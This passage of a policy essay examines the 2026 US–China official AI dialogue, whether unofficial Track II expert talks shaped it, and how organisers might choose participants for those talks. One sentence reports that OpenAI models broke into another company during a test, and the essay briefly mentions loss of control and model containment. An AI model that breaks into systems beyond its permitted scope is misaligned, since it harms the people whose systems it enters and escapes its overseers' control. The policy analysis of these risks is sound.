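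The two governments added AI to an existing channel run by officials who worked mainly on tariffs. Bessent and He already knew each other from trade negotiations. Caixin Global's *China, U.S. Trade Chiefs Discuss Ways to Boost Cooperation* (2025) describes a video call in December 2025 in which He, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, discussed how to carry out what their presidents had agreed at a summit in South Korea.

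According to CCTV News (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's news service, Bessent and He held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations in New York, which also covered tariff cuts and setting up trade and investment boards. The ministers may therefore have divided their attention between AI and several subjects on which they had much more experience.

The presidents then met in Washington. Their governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to create a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS that the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

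The foreign ministry announced these steps but did not appear to run them. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She suggested asking the department in charge (Beijing Daily, 2026). Her answer supports the view that Fu Ying, whose closest ties are to the foreign ministry, is at some distance from the talks.

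### Whether the November round took place

The two governments' plans for November differed slightly from the start. Xinhua announced that the next round would take place in November, while the White House said the dialogue would meet "by November", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also seemed to count the meetings differently. China's commerce ministry had called the New York talks the first dialogue on AI, but two weeks later the Bloomberg reporter was still asking about a first meeting.

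On 10 November, two members of Trump's cabinet described the preparations quite differently. Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and keep human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that each side had heard the other's perspective in conversations "at a technical level", but that the United States had nothing to announce. He called it "a work in progress" (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)).

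Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Pacific economies. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither that report nor Bessent's account to CNBC the next day, as reported by AsiaOne, mentions a separate round of the AI dialogue.

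An announcement about the AI dialogue would probably have looked like the one about the trade talks. In the same week, China's commerce ministry said that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its agricultural group would soon meet too, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). No similar announcement seems to exist for AI. On 24 November, Caixin ran Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column about what the two governments should discuss next. Its picture caption still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month.

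Most likely, officials held some technical conversations, the presidents discussed AI, and the planned round either did not happen or was not publicized. A checker should record the round as unconfirmed. Calling the Shenzhen summit "the November round" would make the official channel look more established than it is.

So far, the evidence for an agreement on military decisions comes only from the American side. Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as covering only "major" military actions. Xinhua's account of the meeting contains Xi's general remark about human control but no agreement about armed forces. The two presidents may well have agreed in conversation, but the Chinese government has not confirmed it.

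### Whether dialogue participants advised the negotiators

The public accounts of the New York and Shenzhen talks do not name any dialogue participant as a delegate or adviser. Participants could still have given advice privately, particularly in China, where officials often consult academics. But there is little evidence that they were involved, and there is evidence that trade officials ran the channel.

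The closest thing to a connection between the dialogues and governments appears in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Shortly after the Washington summit, its writer spoke to a core participant in the US–China Track II talks, a former OpenAI engineer, and California state senator Jerry McNerney. The writer also quoted someone connected with the Chinese negotiating team, who said there had been very little time in September and the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November.

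The article set out three directions for the talks. The two countries would agree on which risks are major and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. They would also hear from more countries. The first two directions are close to what scientists at the unofficial dialogues have been asking for, and those scientists have focused on "loss of control" more than Bessent has.

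But the article doesn't show who suggested what. The Track II participant and the person close to the negotiators both spoke to a journalist, and may never have spoken to each other. The evidence would be stronger if the Chinese delegation later proposed a definition of "serious loss of control" that matched one in an earlier dialogue's papers.

Experts have also offered advice in public. At a Brookings event on 6 October, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the governments start with "selective sharing", exchanging limited or already public information about incidents before they negotiate what each must disclose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control and how to build closed environments that a model can't escape. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework for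 now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). This advice came after the presidents had agreed to talk, so it can't explain the agreement, but it could still influence what officials do with it.

### Ideas that might have come from the dialogues

In October 2025 the digital economy dialogue run by the National Committee called for a high-level dialogue on loss of control, seven months before the presidents agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent also chose the National Committee as the place to explain his plans in November 2026. But ministers give speeches to many organisations, and the governments gave the official dialogue to trade negotiators rather than to the laboratories and safety experts the delegates had wanted. Its agreed purpose, to discuss "AI-related risks and benefits",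 is also much broader than loss of control.

The other candidate is the incident channel, which could be a first piece of the emergency preparedness agreements that IDAIS signatories requested in Venice in September 2024. The timing fits, but the idea is so common that the match is only weak evidence of the dialogues' influence. Governments that fear accidents have been setting up hotlines since the Cuban missile crisis, and Trump and Xi were discussing military crisis communications at the same summit.

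The IDAIS meeting in London is even weaker evidence of influence, although its timing is more suggestive. Its signatories called AI-enabled cyberattacks a common threat in April 2026, and the presidents agreed to talk the following month. But new models had just shown anyone following AI how serious the threat was. If scientists and governments were both reacting to those models, the statement and the agreement would have come close together even if no official had read the statement.

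### Experts or cyberattacks

Those models are the main rival explanation for the official talks. In the week of the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security holes that experts had missed for decades. Bessent had warned that AI could help attackers strike American banks on a large scale and urged the financial sector to prepare. Carnegie expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

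That last point gave Washington a reason to talk to Beijing as well as to its own banks. By early October, top Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by China Daily. A government with a long lead may hope to control a danger by controlling its own companies, but that is less likely to work as the lead shrinks.

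The cyber explanation accounts well for the timing. The unofficial dialogues had been meeting since 2019 and continued throughout 2025, while the official channel was inactive. The new models can explain why Trump agreed to talks in May 2026, which the dialogues' advice can't by itself explain because it had been available all along. The timing of the incident channel fits too, since the governments agreed on it in September, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company during a test. But the May agreement came before that disclosure, so the break-in could only have strengthened an existing interest.

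Putting Bessent, a finance minister, in charge is weaker evidence than it appears that the main worry was attacks on banks. Bessent and He were already running the most active channel between the two governments, so Trump might have given them the subject whatever the worry was.

The explanation also fits Beijing less well than Washington. Xi and other Chinese leaders had talked about keeping AI under human control before these models appeared, and Xi used the phrase again in Shenzhen. Scholars who attend the dialogues had been saying similar things for years, and some of them advise the government. They could plausibly have influenced this language, though "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy and officials may not have meant what the scholars did. R. David Edelman reported on the podcast that Chinese interlocutors now say technology is moving too fast for their own government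 to keep up. Haas expected leaders to turn to experts under that kind of uncertainty.

The case that the experts influenced the American government on anything beyond the decision to talk is even weaker. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A scientists' statement does not seem to have persuaded either man to accept limits.

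The most likely explanation is that cyber capabilities made both leaders want to talk, and that experts may be supplying some of what their officials say. The evidence is good for the first part but only suggestive for the second. Hass, a leading participant in the dialogues, described AI's ability to amplify cyber threats, including threats to critical infrastructure, as the issue most likely to drive the official talks. He thus expected the governments to begin with their own fears rather than his group's full agenda.

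### When like-minded experts have shifted governments

The clearest successes came when leaders already wanted a way out of a problem. Khrushchev and Kennedy were looking for a test ban when the scientists offered them black boxes. The Soviet leadership was already having doubts about the cost of missile defence when its scientists explained why the country might be better off without it. By contrast, the Chinese government did not want official nuclear talks with the United States, and fifteen years of unofficial talks between well-connected American and Chinese experts did not change its mind.

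A proposal also has to be ready when leaders start looking for one, and specific enough for an official to use. Khrushchev could answer the American demand for inspectors by offering three automatic stations, whereas a warning that nuclear tests are dangerous would not have helped him. There was little time to develop a new proposal between May and September 2026, which is a reason to hold dialogues even in years when no government is listening.

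Somebody has to take the proposal to the people who decide. Wiesner did this by taking a job in the White House, and senior Soviet scientists did it through their academy. Evangelista argued that outsiders found it hard to get a hearing in Moscow, but that a Soviet leader, once convinced, could change policy quickly and make the change last. In Washington, he argued, outsiders had many more ways to influence policy, but their opponents had just as many ways to reverse the change later.

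China today resembles the Soviet Union in this respect. Chan told the Brookings audience that an official dialogue matters because it means a "green light from the top in China", after which other parts of the system can start talking. A Chinese scholar with one good route to the leadership may therefore achieve more than an American professor with a dozen friends in Congress and the agencies, as long as that route stays open. In Washington, winning over one adviser or testing institute has not been enough. Anyone hoping to influence American policy would need supporters who keep their influence when a new president takes office, and sometimes when a sitting president changes his mind.

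Governments have also acted most readily when experts asked for little. The test ban left the superpowers free to test underground, and the Lima statement required neither army to give up anything it is known to have wanted. The missile defence treaty is the important exception, because it limited weapons that both countries were building. It is also the case in which the experts began by disagreeing. With so few examples, that may be a coincidence, but the early disagreement could plausibly have helped, because scientists who had once supported missile defences knew which arguments their own generals would use and could answer them.

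The incident channel may soon provide the best test so far of whether ideas from the dialogues reached governments. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December 2026, and their officials still have to decide which incidents to report and how fast. If they publish the rules, researchers could compare them with what the dialogues had already proposed. A shared definition of losing control that used the scientists' earlier wording would be hard to explain by concern about cyberattacks alone. Rules that covered only attacks on banks and power grids would suggest that the governments had listened mainly to their own security agencies.

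## Choosing participants for a more informative dialogue

While American and Chinese officials work out which AI incidents to report to each other, the organisers of unofficial (Track II) dialogues have to decide whom to invite next, which depends on what the meeting is for. Peter Jones, a University of Ottawa professor who has run such meetings, argues in *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015) that critics of Track II often object to cases where the wrong kind of dialogue was held at the wrong time.

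Technical questions need specialists who share a vocabulary. Xu suggests that scientists and companies from the two countries could work on safety benchmarks and testing protocols, or do joint research on deepfakes. Small groups with a common background can do particularly well. Guest and colleagues cite Jones, who thought a few Indian and Pakistani submariners might get past a deadlock that had stopped a larger group. Two people who have each had to shut down a hacked hospital network might get on equally well.

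A dialogue meant to find out whether governments could accept a proposal needs sceptics and former negotiators. Anyone proposing a hotline for AI accidents, for example, should have to defend it to someone who remembers the Chinese spy balloon of 2023. Kimmel recounts that during that incident the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a line set up for such crises, but the Chinese armed forces did not connect the call.

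An organiser who wants the results of a dialogue to reach governments needs to invite serving officials, or people those officials trust. According to Jones, some of the people who worked on each side of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had met earlier in unofficial talks. He doubts that those talks caused the deal, but he is sure they helped the negotiators understand each other's concerns.

Organisers often want all of this from the same 30 people in the same three days.

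### Influence and independence

Jones describes what specialists call the Autonomy Dilemma. Officials listen to people they know, so organisers like to invite retired senior officials. But retired officials tend to think as serving ones do, and there are so few of them that the same ones attend repeatedly. An independent group is freer to have new ideas, but officials may not trust its members enough to listen. The term goes back at least to 2000, when Herman Kraft applied it to Southeast Asia in an article later reprinted in Ball and Kwa's *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region*.

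Dalia Dassa Kaye saw the same problem in *Talking to the Enemy*, her 2007 study of dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia for RAND, an American research organisation. She warned that open-minded participants may have little influence on policymakers. She advised organisers to consider a wide range of people, even some who are hostile to the process, because they may hold important posts later. For example, a Pakistani general who had attended several dialogues became ambassador to Washington, although he had already published a book in favour of cooperation and was not a sceptic.

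Kaye's figures also suggest that soldiers can take part even when their governments are hostile to each other. About 750 people took part in Middle Eastern dialogues during the 1990s, and she estimates that 200 of them came from the military, though the totals include people from outside the region.

Burgess and Burgess argue in *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, a USIP handbook for mediators, that organisers who talk only with moderates can't change the attitudes of anyone more extreme. But Burgess and Burgess would screen out people who have no interest in making peace, because they can do more harm than good. For AI dialogues, this means inviting people who doubt a proposal, but not those who see no point in meeting.

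It also matters what the sceptics are sceptical about. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people with varied views of the other country, so that outsiders don't dismiss the group as too friendly or too hostile. That is good advice, but a delegation could include both hawks and doves on China who all fear losing control of AI. It would look balanced, but the mix of views on China would not make its agreement about AI any more surprising.

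All this guidance comes from experience rather than experiments, and much of it from violent conflicts. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, studied 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian projects and interviewed many of the organisers. Those who wanted to influence decision-makers through insiders relied mainly on choosing the "right" participants, yet most had only vague ideas about how those participants would change anything. In *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a review for donors, Founders Pledge likewise writes that public discussions of Track II are often "extremely fuzzy" about how it works. An organiser can avoid some of this vagueness by noting whom each participant would tell about the meeting and what that listener could decide. If the organiser can't say, the participant should be there only for their expertise.

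One way around the dilemma is for an independent group to draft a proposal and a well-connected group to meet later to criticize it. But people care less about a text they didn't write. Guest and colleagues think dialogues generally work best when participants feel they are creating the results together, so the second group would need the freedom to rewrite the draft.

### Five changes and what they cost

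Inviting declared sceptics does the most to make an agreement informative, provided the organiser can cite an earlier sceptical statement from each of them. It also makes discussion slower and more guarded, because people who expect an attack choose their words carefully. Kaye's RAND study found that dialogues occasionally left participants with a worse opinion of the other side. The clearest sign of failure is a text that the sceptics sign only after the group has deleted everything they objected to. Their signatures then show agreement only with the remaining text, which may say very little.

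Retired officers bring experience of command, and a serving officer is more likely to take their calls than a professor's. However, some conversations become vaguer when they attend, since the scientists may be careful around a former spy. Before each round, the organiser should ask the retired officers when they last discussed the subject with someone still in service. If none of them can name a recent conversation, they can still contribute their experience but no longer give the dialogue a link to people in service.

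Inviting officials as observers lets them hear the arguments themselves instead of reading a summary months later. This change probably reduces candour the most, particularly among Chinese scholars who need official permission to meet foreigners. Jones warned in Global Brief that dialogues can degenerate into an exchange of official positions, and an audience of officials makes that more likely. Inviting them to only one session limits the loss of candour. But if participants repeat their governments' published wording in that session and argue freely in the others, the observers won't learn what the participants think.

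If organisers brief agencies after the dialogue, officials can stay out of the room and still get the results. Çuhadar and Dayton describe an Israeli organisation that ran a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem and passed its ideas to the American mediators before and during the Camp David negotiations, where the mediators tried some of them. But participants will hold back if they think every remark may reach an intelligence service, so the group should agree in advance on what the briefing will contain and give both governments the same document. A briefing has probably failed if the agency asks no questions and never contacts the group again. Kimmel suggests that Washington invite public comments on the AI talks, as it did for the US–China Board of Trade. A written comment would also leave a dated record for anyone who later tries to trace the idea.

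Publishing dissent shows officials which parts of a statement have solid support. The organiser could print the number of participants who backed each paragraph, with a sentence or two from those who didn't. A recorded objection might get a scholar into trouble at home, so the counts should leave out names and countries. Even then, some people will keep quiet to avoid spoiling the result, and journalists may report only the disagreements. If several statements in a row show no dissent, participants are probably hiding their disagreements or settling them before the count.

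### Redesigning a meeting on cyberattacks

Suppose an organiser has 30 seats for a meeting of American and Chinese experts on AI-enabled cyberattacks. In the original plan, 24 seats go to AI scientists, most of whom have already signed warnings about AI. In the redesigned meeting, the organiser keeps eight of these scientists, choosing people who test models' hacking abilities.

| Participants | Original seats | New seats | What they add |
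|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | 24 | 8 | Knowledge of what models can do |
| Company staff | 4 researchers | 4 people who help decide on releases | Whether a developer could comply |
| Former negotiators | 2 | 4 | What each government has refused before |
| Network defenders from banks and hospitals | 0 | 4 | What a warning would let them do |
| Declared sceptics | 0 | 4 | Objections to the proposal |
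| Retired cyber or intelligence officers | 0 | 2 | How security agencies would react |
| Serving officials, as observers for one session | 0 | 4 | A direct route to each government |

Each row is split equally between the two countries, except the first, where two of the eight scientists come from elsewhere. Guest and colleagues expect that including people from other countries will make such a meeting feel less like a contest. The sceptics have argued in print that a rival would cheat on any limit, or that limits would hamper defenders more than criminals.

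Guest and colleagues advise against dwelling on military uses of AI, including cyberattacks, because people readily see national security as zero-sum. The agenda should therefore cover only cyberattacks by criminals on hospitals and banks. Guest and Williams add that developers may be wary of letting employees attend in case they reveal the company's internal progress. Limiting these employees to discussing published test results should reassure their employers, but the best-informed participants will then say less than they know.

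The group needs a specific text to accept or reject. It could, for example, require each government to notify the other before a developer in its country releases a new model that tests show can break into a well-defended network without human help. Guest and Williams explain why a security agency might object. A rival that learns a country is ahead in AI-enabled cyber defence may invest in more sophisticated attacks or look for ways to compete that don't involve computer networks. The retired officers and former negotiators could suggest how little a notice might say and still be useful, and the network defenders could say whether that much information would help them.

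The observers don't sign, which leaves 26 possible signatures. The most informative are those of the four sceptics, the four former negotiators and the four company staff. If all 12 signed the text with its main duty intact, that would be good evidence that the notice is workable and that its wording can survive serious objections. It would also be some evidence that the governments might consider it, but it wouldn't show that either would send the notice.

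A text with 22 signatures, none of them from sceptics, would be much weaker evidence, even though it would look almost unanimous. The organiser would learn more from the sceptics' reasons for refusing to sign. If they all objected to the same clause, participants could work on it at a later meeting.

The new meeting's eight scientists can't cover as much technical ground as 24, and the group is much less likely to produce a joint statement. The funder should agree beforehand that a clear account of why the group failed to agree counts as a result.

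### What organisers should publish

Outsiders can judge a meeting properly only if the organiser discloses how participants were chosen, who declined, who paid and which governments received a briefing. The organiser should publish the selection criteria before sending invitations, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the people who accepted. It should also say who made the final choice and whether a government, host or funder nominated anyone.

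Naming those who declined would embarrass them and make them less likely to accept next time, but the organiser can publish how many guests of each type were invited and how many declined. In the invented meeting, suppose 51 people were invited and 21 declined: nine of the 13 company staff, six of the ten sceptics, four of the six retired officers and two of the ten scientists. Readers would then know that most of the invited company staff and sceptics had declined, and would take the agreement of those who came as weaker evidence of what other companies and sceptics think.

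Some participants may need anonymity, so Guest and colleagues suggest naming only those who benefit from publicity and saying publicly that others attended. Full openness has advantages too. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar Conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, thought that letting journalists in had kept it from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". Guest and colleagues suspect that confidentiality usually matters more, which is probably true for a meeting of Americans and Chinese about cyberattacks.

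Jones says organisers must be scrupulously open about who is paying and refuse money that comes with demands. Guest and colleagues think the Pugwash Conferences lost credibility in the United States because so much of their money came from one donor, Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism. An AI dialogue should name its funders, give the amounts and say whether any of them has campaigned for the policy under discussion.

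The list of briefings should give the agency, the date and whether the text was already final. It should also state that no participant spoke for a government. George Shultz, in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, recalled worrying as secretary of state that unofficial talks would confuse other countries about the American position. More than once, he had his department tell a foreign government that the US government had nothing to do with a dialogue. If an agency accepts a briefing only if it is kept confidential, the organiser can still publish how many such briefings took place in each country.
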